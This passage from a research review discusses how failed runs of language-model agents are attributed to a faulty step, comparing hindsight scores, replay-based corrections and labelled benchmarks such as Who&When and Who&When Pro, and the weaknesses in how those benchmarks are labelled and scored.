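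Choosing the step where the agent was least confident gave the same gains as the hindsight score, 8.54 and 3.33 points. The two methods picked the same step in 23 of the 30 failures, so their results are not independent. When Zhang removed the information about the outcome from the hindsight score, the recovery rate didn't change. Choosing the alternative by its replay results, instead of taking the agent's default alternative, added 7.5 points. In this test, most of the benefit evidently came from trying out actions. A fresh set of replays on the same failures, with a choice among all 1,324 eligible steps, left it unclear how much choosing the step and choosing the alternative each contributed.

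Yang and colleagues' *InT* makes a comparison like Zhang's first one, but in mathematical reasoning. It used 334 problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts. The model compared one of its failed solutions with a correct one, picked the first wrong step and proposed a replacement. Continuing from the replacement succeeded 1.56% of the time, compared with 0.071% from the original step. Sampling the original step again succeeded only 0.073% of the time, so resampling misses this kind of consistent mistake.

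But the replacement also contained outside information. When the model had no correct solution to compare against, its proposed steps succeeded only 0.171% of the time. To show that the model had found where the solution went wrong, Yang and colleagues would also need to try equally well-informed corrections at other steps.

Zhang's audit covers one 7-billion-parameter agent in one environment, with an adapted version of HCAPO's score, so it can't establish that hindsight scores generally fail to find causes. It does show that a positive result against one baseline can become inconclusive against a more relevant one, and other studies can use the same test. Zhang also briefly trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. After six updates, successes on 128 tasks had fallen from 77 to 70 with outcome information and to 72 without it. In the version with outcome information, rewards differed within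 only 7 of the 96 groups, so the hindsight score had little chance to affect training.

### Benchmarks for finding the faulty step

Another way to test an explanation is to compare it with labelled failures. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from systems in which several language-model agents work together. Humans labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses these labels to test whether an advantage signal, a form of credit left over from training, can explain failures by locating errors.

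Language models have had difficulty identifying the exact step that caused a failure. In the original tests, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) had models read the whole log at once, read it step by step, or narrow down the location by binary search. The best step-level accuracy was 25.5% on the shorter logs and 8.8% on the longer ones. In October 2026, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* found that step accuracy was still low for every model it prompted directly. On the shorter logs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse than one with 0.5 billion, and on the longer logs, commercial models were only modestly better than much smaller open ones.

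These labels come from people reading transcripts, so a model's answer can differ from a label without being wrong about the cause. Papers also define the target step differently. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* uses the earliest critical error, whereas *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses the step at which failure becomes unrecoverable. If an agent misreads a file at step 5 and could still correct itself until step 20, the target is step 5 under the first definition and step 20 under the second.

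Some failures have several causes, and others have none among the agent's actions, so a benchmark with exactly one faulty step per run can't represent them. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failures on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, and removed 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused them. In the other 88, annotators could mark several contributing steps.

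To create failures with a known faulty step, *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, inserts an error there and lets the agents continue. It keeps the run only if it now fails, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. This produced 12,326 failures across text, images and video.

*CatchBench* (2026) lists two more collections with human labels, AgentErrorBench and CUAErrorBench. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduces another, TraceElephant, which also records what each agent saw at every step.

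| Benchmark | Failed runs | How the faulty step was identified |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | People read the logs |
| AgentErrorBench | 200 | Experts annotated the runs |
| CUAErrorBench | 204 | People annotated runs of computer-use agents |
| TraceElephant | 176 in two of its subsets | Annotators labelled the recorded runs |
| MCP-Atlas failures | 88 | Annotators marked contributing steps |
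| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | Executed change: an inserted error turned success into failure |

*CoEvo-RSI* reports that performance on the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro is nearly saturated, so it tests only the 1,750 text runs with several agents. The excluded runs make up about 72% of the text runs, so a high average over all text runs could hide poor results on the harder, multi-agent ones.

High accuracy may also come from clues unrelated to what caused the failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that a step's position helps predict the label across all 6,257 text runs in Who&When Pro. For one agent system, whether a step included written reasoning also helped predict the label.

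Counting near misses as correct can mislead when runs are short. *DeFA* (2026) reports accuracy for the exact step, within one step and within three steps. The wider margins are reasonable for a long log, where being two steps off still saves an engineer a lot of reading. But in one set of failures described in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), the median run has only two turns, so any guess in such a run is within one step of the answer.

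Executed labels can be wrong when agents act randomly. Suppose an agent would have failed 20% of the time from the chosen step even without an inserted error. One in five harmless changes would then appear to turn success into failure, and the benchmark would label them as causes. Running the agent several times from the same step without the error would show how often this happens.
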